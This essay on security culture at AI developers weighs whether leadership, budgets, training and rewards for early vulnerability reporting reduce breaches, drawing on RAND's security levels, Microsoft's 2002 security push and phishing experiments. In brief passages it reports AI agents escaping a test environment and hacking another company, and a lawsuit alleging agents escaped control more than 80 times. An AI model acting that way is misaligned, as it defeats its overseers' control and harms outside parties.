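# Leadership and Incentives in the Security Culture of AI Developers: Does Rewarding Early Vulnerability Reporting Work?

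## Security culture, vulnerabilities and how success is measured

Companies that build AI systems depend on their staff to notice and report weaknesses. Executives influence whether this happens through what they say, what they fund, how they train people and what they reward. The central question is whether rewarding people who find and report vulnerabilities early makes systems safer. Larger rewards bring in more reports of serious flaws from outside researchers, and in one experiment with students they were associated with code that had fewer detectable flaws. There is no direct evidence that rewarding an AI company's own engineers prevents breaches, so the case for doing it relies on inference from other settings.

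A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a system that someone could use to break its security. It can be a mistake in code, a storage folder open to the wrong people, or a forgotten copy of a secret file. An AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains and runs its own large AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

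Security culture means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how people in an organisation treat security when nobody is checking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, similarly defines it in *Cyber security culture principles* (June 2025) as "the collective understanding of what is normal and valued in the workplace". The NCSC puts much of the responsibility on leaders. Kate R writes in *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security* that leaders shape culture through their own behaviour and what they choose to acknowledge and reward. In *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025), the NCSC describes a healthy workplace as one where leaders motivate their teams "with the right incentives". These are practitioners' recommendations, not measured effects, and Kate R concedes that the NCSC is still learning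 how to change a culture systematically.

### What an AI developer has to protect

A model's weights hold more of its value in one place than anything else a thief could steal. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why in its report on securing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but a thief with the weights could at that time run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also avoid the company's restrictions on customers and its monitoring of them. RAND counted 38 ways to get at the weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in.

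They then drew on interviews with about thirty experts to define five security levels, each meant to stop a particular kind of attacker, and listed benchmark measures for each level. Most of the measures are technical, but some concern leadership, training and reporting.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | A measure that first appears at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | New staff receive basic security training |
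| 2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts | Management publicly backs a security mindset; the company runs a bug bounty |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff can easily report any security risk to leadership, which investigates it |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers | The security team has the power to refuse compromises |
| 5 | Plausibly, the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Security takes strong priority over keeping systems available |

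A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for valid reports of vulnerabilities. RAND's benchmarks do not include an internal bounty, which pays or otherwise rewards a company's own staff for such reports, at any level. RAND meant the benchmarks as a rough calibration, not a standard, and the experts disagreed much more about the top levels than about the bottom two. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 out of reach.

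The levels have since become a common yardstick. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the security of model weights as an element shared by twelve companies' policies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, places the leading developers at roughly level 3. This is one analyst's judgement, and the essay also describes lapses at Anthropic that cast some doubt on it. In March 2026 the company mistakenly exposed the source code of its Claude Code application, and in April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day a limited release began. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements intended to let developers reach level 5, the highest, by 2028 or 2029.

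A developer can lose more than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are held in code, documents and people's memories, and even a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can leak them. Developers can also lose training data, user data and internal credentials, which give people and programs access to a system. Attackers took several of these from the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in two breaches in October 2026 (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). In the first, attackers took customers' account details and credentials. In the second, attackers entered through an outside cloud provider, reached development machines and accessed datasets.

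AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, add a newer problem, because an agent with an engineer's permissions can do as much damage as the engineer could. Thiergart and colleagues treat a compromised or misaligned model as a form of insider threat. In one real case, OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (July 2026).

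A single engineer is often the first to see a weakness, since few people know how any one part of the company runs. RAND gives the example of researchers who copy weights to a separate server to work with them, which leaves copies that nobody tracks. The researcher who made a copy knows about it, but the security team may not. The same is true of a temporary permission that nobody withdrew, or an AI agent with more access than its task needs. A flaw deep inside purchased software, however, may be as hard for engineers to see as for anyone else.

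### The path from flaw to repair

A flaw goes through five steps from when it is introduced to when it stops being dangerous, and leaders can influence each step in different ways. For example, an engineer might copy model weights to an ordinary server to track down a bug.

| Step | In the example | Levers that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | The engineer makes the copy | Training; budgets for tools that make the safe way the easy way; pay and reviews tied to security |
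| Noticed | A colleague comes across the copy | Training; paid time to look; rewards for finding flaws |
| Reported | The colleague tells the security team | Messages from the top; rewards; protection from punishment |
| Triaged | The security team confirms the problem and ranks its urgency | Budgets for reviewers |
| Repaired | Engineers delete the copy and block new ones | Budgets; authority to delay other work; pay and reviews tied to security |

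Triage means checking incoming reports, discarding the wrong ones and ranking the rest by urgency. Protection from punishment usually means a just culture, a rule that staff can report honest mistakes without punishment while management still punishes recklessness. This protection matters most when the person best placed to report a flaw also caused it, as in the case of the engineer with the copied weights.

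A reward for reporting acts mainly on the second and third steps, so its value depends on what happens at the others. In a hypothetical company with 100 flaws, staff notice 40 and report 20. Reviewers confirm 90% of the reports, and engineers repair 60% of the confirmed flaws before an attacker finds them, or about 11. A generous reward then persuades staff to report all 40. If reviewers and engineers maintain those rates, the company repairs about 22 flaws in time. If the extra load halves the share that engineers repair in time, the company still repairs only about 11, despite paying for 20 more reports.

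### Early in what sense, and reported by whom

"Early" can mean before the product ships or soon after someone notices the flaw, and a report can be early in one sense but not the other. An engineer who spots a design flaw in January and mentions it in June, a week before launch, reports it before release but months after noticing it. An outside researcher who finds a five-year-old flaw and reports it the same afternoon is prompt, even though the product shipped long ago.

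An AI developer's models need protection before launch, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training has produced them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and potentially dangerous models probably run inside companies, out of public view. Some of these have no safeguards because staff need them that way for testing. A flaw in the servers that hold such a model is urgent even if no customer will ever use the model. Reporting flaws quickly has also become more important. The same essay puts the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours in 2026. If that is even roughly right, an employee who notices a flaw on Friday and waits until Monday to report it may be too late.

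Who reports a vulnerability matters as much as when, and most research on rewards concerns outsiders. An outside researcher chooses which company to examine, usually cannot see its private code, and may earn nothing without a bounty. An engineer on staff can see the code and the plans, and draws a salary either way, but may have written the flaw or share an office with the person who did, and has a career at the company to think about. An engineer can also create flaws and then collect rewards for finding them, which an outsider ordinarily cannot do. Results like those in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), which studies Google's payments to outside researchers, are therefore good evidence that money attracts skilled attention but weak evidence about what keeps employees silent.

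Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks in their policies. These figures need care because the sample extends well beyond AI developers to any company whose products have substantial AI capabilities, and a company with no public channel may still listen well to its own staff. They do show that many companies selling AI lack even a basic way for outsiders to tell them about flaws.

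### Four measures of success

Evaluators can judge a reward scheme by counting reports, valid reports, repairs and harmful incidents. Each count is a more valuable measure than the one before it, but they also get harder to measure in roughly that order, which is why so much of the research stops at the first two.

Vulnerability reports are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. If a company receives 20 reports one year and 40 the next, its systems may contain twice as many flaws, or the same number of flaws and staff who have become twice as willing to report them. The first is bad news, while the second is what a healthy security culture should produce. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, and an executive who welcomes it may be mistaking reluctance to report for better security.

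One solution is to create a known number of events to report. RAND's level 3 measures include a suggestion that the security team stage attacks on staff to check whether they report them. If the team stages 50 and staff report 35, the reporting rate is 70%, regardless of how many real attacks occur that year. However, the rate covers only the kind of event staged, and an engineer who promptly reports a suspicious email may still not report a colleague's careless code.

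Developers can also measure flaws without relying on anyone's willingness to report them. *Security Incentivization* (2026), the experiment with students, used static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Some teams received bonus points tied to the scanners' results, and those teams had fewer security issues relative to the size of their code. But a scanner finds only the patterns it has rules for, and scanning code won't reveal that a contractor has too much access.

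A report is valid if reviewers confirm that it describes a real vulnerability that was not already known. Counting only valid reports removes noise and discourages people from submitting guesses. But unless reviewers also grade severity, a trivial flaw counts as much as one that gives access to the model weights. Among staff, the count also leaves out a second engineer's report of the same flaw, even though two people speaking up is a better sign for the culture than one.

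Repairs are a better measure of success than reports, because a reported flaw is as useful to an attacker as an unreported one until it is fixed. The useful figures are how many confirmed flaws the company has fixed, how serious they were and how long each fix took. The total alone is not enough, because a company can easily raise it by fixing the simple flaws first.

Security efforts are meant to prevent harmful incidents, but counting incidents is a poor way to measure success over a short period, partly because serious breaches are rare. Suppose a company suffers one every two years on average, at random, and a reward scheme halves that rate. The chance of two years without a breach is then about 61% with the scheme and 37% without it, so a clean record over two years is only slight evidence that the scheme works.

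Breaches also come to light late, or never. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers who stole the text of users' requests from three AI hosting companies for months before researchers caught them. Fireworks discovered its first breach on 6 October 2026 and published a fuller account on 9 November, which is quick by comparison. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Better monitoring makes the number of breaches even harder to interpret, because a company that improves its detection will record more of them at first.

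Public databases provide little information about technical vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that most public incidents concerned harmful or false content rather than technical vulnerabilities. Sometimes the number of security incidents becomes public only through a lawsuit. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company's agents had escaped control more than 80 times. If the allegation is true, anyone who had judged OpenAI's security by the incidents in the news probably greatly underestimated how many there were.

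## Messages, budgets and authority from the top

Staff judge an executive's message about security by what happens when security conflicts with other goals. Suppose the head of an AI developer announces that protecting model weights comes first. A week later, an engineer asks to postpone a training run by two days because the servers hold copies of weights that nobody can account for. If the manager agrees and nobody blames the engineer for the delay, colleagues learn that raising such problems is part of the job. If the manager refuses, they learn the opposite, and a second announcement will do little to change their minds. Over many decisions about which work to delay, fund and praise, the message either fades or becomes a norm, meaning something colleagues expect of one another.

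Developers often feel pressure to put other tasks ahead of security. For *DASP*, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists about what would lead developers to adopt secure practices. One obstacle was developers' frustration when managers did not support them in putting security first. Colleagues who already worked securely reminded developers why the extra effort was worthwhile. The researchers recruited the engineers through their own industry contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how the problem feels than of how common it is. Engineers at an AI developer racing its rivals probably feel this pressure at least as strongly.

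### The Gates memo

In January 2002, after a year of highly publicised computer viruses, Microsoft's chairman Bill Gates made security the company's highest priority. The idea came partly from employees below him. According to Microsoft's *celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard spent two hours in December 2001 explaining vulnerabilities to Gates, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it. A few days later Craig Mundie, a senior executive, proposed that the company focus on security, privacy, reliability and business practices.

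Gates announced the Trustworthy Computing programme in an email to all full-time staff on 15 January, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints the email in full. He told staff that when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". He also wrote that Microsoft was training all its developers in secure coding and would carry out intensive reviews in the Windows division and throughout the company. He named no budget, offered no reward for finding flaws and did not mention stopping other work.

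Outsiders had reasons to doubt Gates. The Register's reporter pointed out that his example of good practice, a change to the Outlook email program, came only after years of public humiliation. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) noted that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it better odds than the others because it came from the top executive. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) argued that Microsoft would have to earn trust.

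In February, Microsoft's Windows division stopped developing its next server system while staff took security training and reviewed existing code. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported a planned pause of one month, along with two senior security appointments. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reported that the pause lasted nearly two months. Microsoft also delayed the release of the server system and a test version of its SQL Server database, as eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push* reported, and required new developers to take the security training within 30 days of joining. The delays would have been hard to ignore, even for engineers who had ignored the email.

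Gates put the cost at more than $100 million. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, attributed most of it to the pause, which took 8,500 engineers off their normal work. The total comes to roughly $12,000 per engineer. A Microsoft vice president later gave larger figures of ten weeks, $200 million and some 11,000 engineers trained, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003*. The two accounts may cover different activities.

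The company later made parts of the campaign permanent. Lipner and Howard (2005), who worked at Microsoft, described the resulting process in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Engineers working on most networked or business software had to take security training every year, and a central security team, independent of the people building a product, had to review it before release. This Final Security Review gave top management an assessment of how well the software was likely to withstand attack, rather than a simple pass or fail, so its effect still depended on how executives responded. Lipner and Howard wrote that the original campaign would have been much harder without top management's active support, because it disrupted product teams' plans, resources and schedules.

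Microsoft's later flaw counts looked good. The table shows how many security bulletins (public notices of flaws and their fixes) Microsoft issued, according to its 2004 blog post *Security Progress at Microsoft*. The Windows figures include only bulletins that the company rated critical or important.

| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins without the new process | Bulletins with it |
|---|---|---|---|
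| Windows server systems | First 320 days on the market: Windows 2000, then Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

For the Windows systems, this is a drop from one serious bulletin every eight days to one every five weeks. Critics objected that Microsoft had rated severity differently in the two periods, since its older scale had no "important" level. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) replied that staff had re-rated the old bulletins under the new rules. This corrects for the change of scale, but Microsoft was still rating its own bulletins, and a single bulletin can cover several flaws. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons have a further weakness because each follows one product as it ages, and people may have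 found the easiest flaws first. But if more outsiders were looking for flaws in 2003 than in 2000, the Windows comparison understates the improvement.

Lipner and Howard found the results encouraging but called it "premature" to claim conclusively that the process had improved security. I would be surprised if the campaign contributed nothing to a fall this large.

However, the counts cannot show how much the memo itself contributed, because training, code review, new tools and safer default settings came at the same time. Without the two-month pause, the memo might have achieved very little.

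Fewer flaws also did not guarantee fewer incidents. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes even though a fix had been available for months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. In *What security push?*, a 2007 post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, a former member of Microsoft's outside advisory board accepted that the company's code had definitely improved. But serious flaws were still appearing in new products, including one very similar to a flaw Microsoft had known about for years, and the writer complained that managers were treating security as a one-time campaign. Microsoft launched another company-wide effort, the Secure Future Initiative, in 2023.

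An AI developer could copy the pause, but the pause would protect it less. Microsoft was fixing software before customers installed it, whereas an AI developer's existing weights remain a target for theft while its engineers are in training. A two-month delay may also set a developer back further when rivals release new models every few weeks. The visible sacrifice probably carries over best, since engineers anywhere can see whether a launch date moved.

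### What employees say about their managers

Surveys offer a broader test of whether management support matters. For *Top Management Championship and Individual Behaviour Towards Information Security*, Hu, Dinev and colleagues (2008) emailed graduates of one university's information systems programme and received 148 usable responses, a response rate of about 17%. Respondents rated how strongly their top managers believed in security and how much they took part in it, for example by allocating resources or attending meetings. Respondents also rated their own attitudes, the expectations of people around them, their sense of control over security, and their intention to follow the rules.

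Managers' participation was associated with more favourable attitudes among employees (a path coefficient of 0.43), stronger expectations from others (0.31) and a greater sense of control (0.33). A path coefficient estimates how strongly one factor moves with another when the other factors in the model are held constant. Managers' beliefs predicted their participation (0.54) but had no significant direct link to employees' attitudes or the expectations they faced, so beliefs seemed to matter only when managers acted on them. Expectations from others were the strongest predictor of intention (0.51, compared with 0.19 for a person's own attitude). This fits the idea that leaders influence security mainly by changing what colleagues expect of each other.

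Respondents also gave their managers an average of 3.77 for belief in security but 2.57 for participation. Many respondents apparently worked for executives who valued security but took little part in it.

Hu, Dinev and colleagues (2012) extended the model in *Managing Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies*. In this survey, management participation also shaped the organisation's culture, which then affected employees' attitudes and sense of control. Participation and culture influenced intentions entirely through employees' beliefs about compliance. A basic weakness of both surveys is that the same person rated the managers and reported the intention. Someone who cares about security may notice managers' efforts more, which would produce a correlation even if the managers had no influence. In 2008 the researchers ran a statistical check for this kind of bias and found none,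 but that check can miss moderate bias.

*Seeing the forest and the trees*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, combined the results of 25 studies of compliance with security policies. The table shows some of its effect sizes, where zero means no relationship and larger numbers mean a stronger one.

| Factor | Effect size for compliance |
|---|---|
| Employee's attitude | 0.571 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.543 |
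| Expectations of others | 0.536 |
| Top management commitment | 0.470 |
| Certainty of detection | 0.411 |
| Organisational support | 0.330 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.111 |
| Rewards | 0.048 |

Management commitment ranked just below employees' own attitudes and norms, and far above rewards. But the figure for commitment appears to rest on only three studies. Their close agreement is reassuring, but three similar surveys can share the same bias. In 2019, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot extended the work to 95 papers and 401 separate variables in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, because competing theories and inconsistent findings had left it unclear what drives compliance.

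Employees may not do what they say they intend to do. Of the 25 studies in the 2017 analysis, 21 measured intentions and five measured actual compliance (one measured both). The effect of rewards was negative in studies of intention (−0.274) but positive in studies of actual compliance (0.193). Even the compliance studies relied on self-reports, such as agreement with the statement "I comply with the policy".

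These surveys also measured compliance with policy rather than vulnerability reporting, the outcome that matters most here. Compliance means following a known rule, such as scanning for viruses, while reporting a vulnerability often means interrupting other people's work over a problem that no rule describes. Management support may matter more for reporting because the person reporting takes a greater risk, but the surveys did not test that.

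### Technical executives and reported breaches

Other researchers have compared companies' leadership with their records of security breaches, rather than studying employees. Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang (2013) used data from 2003 to 2008 in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*. They found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to suffer a breach, and that those executives' pay arrangements were also linked to breaches.

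The relationship with team membership may be weak. *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status*, an early poster by Kwon, Rees and Wang, drew on news reports of 232 breaches at public companies. Its preliminary estimate implies that the odds of a breach were about 31% lower with an IT executive on the team, but the data were compatible with anything from 55% lower to 6% higher.

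Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, examined large and medium-sized listed American companies from 2005 to 2013, covering 9,633 firm-years (one company observed for one year) and 127 reported breaches. They counted executives as IT experts if they had a relevant degree or had held an IT job. In the model that included all three leadership features, companies whose chief executive had IT expertise had about 78% higher odds of a reported breach, and companies with a board committee on technology had nearly three times the odds. Companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise had about 56% lower odds. Having a chief information officer made no detectable difference.

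Haislip and colleagues had predicted this pattern, arguing that expert chief executives and technology committees improve monitoring, so their companies detect and report more breaches, while expert finance chiefs install controls that prevent them. This is possible. If a company suffers four breaches a year and notices two, a new chief executive might cut the true number to three and make sure the company notices them all. Reported breaches would then rise from two to three even though security had improved. But the data contain only reported breaches, so almost any result could be interpreted as better security, with a rise attributed to detection and a fall to prevention. A finance chief who fears the consequences of disclosure could also keep the count low, and Haislip and colleagues found that finance chiefs were more likely than chief executives to leave in the year of a reported breach.

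Selection is another explanation. Companies may appoint technical leaders because they already have problems, and Haislip's earlier research found that companies disclosing weaknesses in their IT controls were more likely to hire a chief executive with IT expertise afterwards. Alternatively, well-run companies may be more likely both to appoint technical leaders and to protect their systems, which would make those leaders look more effective than they are. Haislip and colleagues tried to correct for selection using factors that they assumed affect appointments but not breaches. However, two of these factors, volatile earnings and a low-cost business strategy, differed clearly between breached and unbreached companies in their raw comparison. This makes the correction less convincing, although company size might explain some of the difference. The researchers acknowledged that they could not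 rule out that companies with technical leaders really suffer more breaches.

These results also rest on few breaches. The reported percentages imply that only about 12 of the 127 breaches occurred under a chief executive with IT expertise, five at companies with a technology committee and four under an expert finance chief. The researchers were encouraged that no breaches occurred at companies with both a technology committee and an expert chief executive (15 firm-years) or finance chief (25 firm-years). At the sample's average rate, that many firm-years would produce about half a breach, so finding none is not evidence that these combinations protect companies.

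A later study by the same group, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, covered 2005 to 2017 and reversed the finding on chief executives. Their IT expertise was associated with fewer breaches. Having a chief information officer in the top team was also associated with fewer breaches, although it had made no difference in the earlier study. The results held in a matched sample of companies and under further checks for selection bias. The longer period makes this the better evidence, but the finding on chief executives deserves caution because it changed direction when the researchers extended the data.

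Boards may need time as well as expertise. Hsu and Wang found in *Too Busy to Monitor?* (2021) that companies whose directors sat on many connected boards had more reported security incidents, especially when the busy directors were independent. They counted only incidents that reached the news, and well-connected companies may attract more press coverage, although the researchers controlled for company size.

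Breaches that outsiders reveal, for instance when criminals publish stolen data, would give a fairer test, because their discovery depends less on a company's own monitoring. The existing studies are also only indirect evidence about AI developers. Their data end in 2017, before model weights were worth what they are now, and mostly cover companies whose main exposure was customer or employee records. The studies give some support to putting a technically competent person in the top team, but they do not show that doing so makes engineers report flaws.

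### How much to spend

Executives also show their priorities through budgets. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model of how much a company should spend on security. The expected loss from a breach is its probability multiplied by its estimated cost. Spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it less than the one before. The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

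Suppose an AI developer faces a 20% chance this year of a breach that would cost it $100 million, an expected loss of $20 million, and that spending $z million on security reduces the probability of a breach to 20% ÷ (1 + 0.8z). The budget that minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss is then $3.75 million. It reduces the probability to 5% and the expected loss to $5 million, for a total of $8.75 million. Doubling the budget to $7.5 million would reduce the expected loss by only about another $2.1 million, less than the extra $3.75 million spent.

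Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of such curves, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This figure is an upper limit under the model's assumptions, not a target. In the example, the limit is about $7.4 million, nearly twice the best budget.

Those assumptions may fit AI developers badly. Some protections work only when they are complete. If $5 million buys nothing useful but $15 million buys an isolated network that removes the whole $20 million expected loss, the company should spend the $15 million, which is 75% of that loss. The basic model also counts only the company's own losses. If stolen weights let a criminal or a hostile state harm other people, the best budget for society is higher than the best one for shareholders. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a leading intelligence agency will steal a particular model,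 so an executive can justify very different budgets by changing that one guess.

The model also assumes that spending improves security, but that depends on how people use what the company buys. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examined data breaches at American hospitals and distinguished hospitals that built security technology into their work from those that adopted it symbolically, mainly to satisfy outsiders. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and symbolic adoption made the investments less effective. The researchers had to infer which hospitals had adopted the technology symbolically, so the distinction is less certain than if they had observed staff directly.

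Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure had lower failure rates afterwards than those that invested in response to one. External pressure to invest weakened the benefit of investing early. Organisations that invest early may be better managed, so this does not prove that timing caused the difference.

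Healthcare organisations mainly protect patient records, and their staff are not building the systems they use. But an AI developer can make the same mistake by buying an expensive tool that detects unusual copying of model weights and then assigning nobody to read the alerts.

### What governments ask of leaders

Official guidance now recommends most of these things. In its culture principles, the NCSC asks leaders to take responsibility for their effect on security culture, and organisations to build enough trust for people to be open about security. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), which the NCSC published with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other countries' agencies, calls for leadership and organisational structures that make security a top business priority. CISA's broader *Secure by Design* guidance for software makers is more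 concrete, recommending that they put a senior executive in charge of product security, report regularly to the board and create internal incentives for security.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) begins with staff awareness of AI-specific threats. Organisations that follow it are expected to include AI security in their training and keep the material up to date. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification later that year. Most of the code covers how to design, test and maintain AI systems, and executives decide for themselves what to fund first or whom to praise.

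None of this guidance comes with experimental evidence that companies following it have fewer breaches. It is still reasonable advice, and much of it is inexpensive to follow, but a company can appoint a responsible executive just for show, as a hospital can with software it buys.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well AI developers do on this, because they can read a company's published security policy but probably only its staff know whether the security team has ever stopped a launch. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimated that the leading developers are at roughly RAND's level 3. If so, their leaders may say that security matters without giving the security team the authority to enforce it, because RAND expects a security team to be able to refuse compromises only from level 4.

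## What security training achieves

Executives can also pay for training, which may help people notice flaws and know where to report them. Awareness training teaches all staff about common threats such as phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or running harmful software. Secure-coding training teaches developers to avoid and find flaws in their code. Some companies also train a volunteer in each team, known as a security champion, to help colleagues with security.

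Large experiments suggest that awareness training does little to stop people falling for phishing, although one of them found that ordinary staff can report phishing quickly and keep doing so for long periods. There is less evidence on training for developers. Workshops seem to make teams discuss security more, but the researchers did not measure whether the code became safer.

### Phishing experiments

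Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who falls for one a page explaining the mistake, which is called embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested this approach at a company whose employees ranged from logistics workers to accountants. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter experiment at a large company in Switzerland. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of the training page at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied a mandatory course that staff at an American financial technology company took before receiving a test email. All four studies compared randomly assigned groups, including one that received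 no extra training.

| Experiment | Staff | Length and test emails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | About 14,700 | 15 months, eight emails each | The trained half clicked 16% more often |
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | 4,554 | Six weeks, three emails each | Training reduced repeated mistakes, but a warning email worked about as well |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Eight months, one email a month | Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often |
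| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | About five months, one email each | No significant change: 10.5% of trained staff clicked, against 9.8% of untrained staff |

The improvement from training at UC San Diego Health was small compared with the differences in click rates between emails. Fewer than 2% of staff clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. If 1,000 untrained employees received the vacation email, about 310 would click, compared with about 308 of 1,000 trained employees. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once.

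A reduction of 1.7 points is even less useful when an attacker needs only one person to click. If an attacker emails 20 engineers at an AI developer and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is about 88%. Training that lowers each engineer's chance to 8.3% reduces this to about 82%. Ho and colleagues suggest that money may be better spent on technical protection, such as physical login devices or password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct site.

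In the 15-month experiment, training even seemed to make people worse, perhaps because it gave them a false sense of safety. Among survey respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people surveyed gave complete answers, so this explanation is tentative. In the same experiment, a short warning above the test emails cut clicks by 64%. This probably overstates the effect of such warnings in normal use, since the company did not put them on real suspicious emails and staff could have learned that a warning meant a test.

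Training did help in the six-week experiment. Among people who had fallen for at least one email, 7.9% of the untrained group (ten people) fell for all three, compared with 0.7% (one person) of those who saw the training page. In another group, people who made a mistake received only an email warning that a second mistake would mean mandatory training, and 1.5% of them (two people) fell for all three. Lain and colleagues concluded that the reminder helped and the content did not. I find this plausible, but the counts are small. The company also copied the warning to the employee's manager, so embarrassment may have contributed.

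The financial technology company's result is only weak evidence against training, because the untrained group had just 462 people and the data are compatible with anything from a click rate about two percentage points lower after training to one 3.5 points higher. The result therefore doesn't contradict the small benefit at UC San Diego Health. Together, the experiments suggest that extra awareness training has an effect near zero, and that its design can make it slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

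### Why completion rates say little

Companies can easily count how many people finish a course, but a high completion rate doesn't show that the course works. At the financial technology company, 89% of staff finished the experiment, but the trained groups did no better. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 84% of staff were up to date with a mandatory annual course, but those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Ho and colleagues had no group that had never taken the course, but if its lessons worked and then faded, recent participants should have done better.

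People can also complete training without paying it much attention. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the embedded training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Earlier laboratory studies may have found more positive results because their volunteers had agreed to spend time learning. In one study, participants trained for 15 minutes.

Even among people who finish training, its effect is hard to separate from the traits of those who finish. Staff who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later test email than those who started one but did not finish. Among staff who received a plain information page, each additional completion was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, partly because only people who kept clicking were shown several pages. Ho and colleagues interpreted the difference between the two formats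 as evidence that interactive content teaches something. However, interactive exercises take more effort to finish, so the people who finish them may simply be more conscientious.

Click rates can also mislead executives. Rozema and Davis graded their test emails on a difficulty scale from NIST, the American standards agency, and found that staff clicked on 7% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. A security team under pressure to show progress could roughly halve its click rate by sending easier tests.

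### Staff as reporters

The most useful results of the 15-month experiment come from a button the company added to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Participants used it 14,401 times, mostly for test emails, and the rate did not decline. About 10% of reports of test emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Staff were right about 68% of the time, or 79% if spam counts as correct. An automated filter checked the reports first, which left the security team about 1.5 a day to examine by hand. In the last five months alone, reports of real phishing led the researchers to 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

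Reporting works well here because only one of the 20 engineers in the earlier example has to report the email, whereas all 20 have to avoid clicking to keep an attacker out. Employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the test emails they received. If each of the 20 engineers independently had the same chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. The report still has to come before someone else's click does any damage. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for nine of the 17 test emails that were both reported and clicked.

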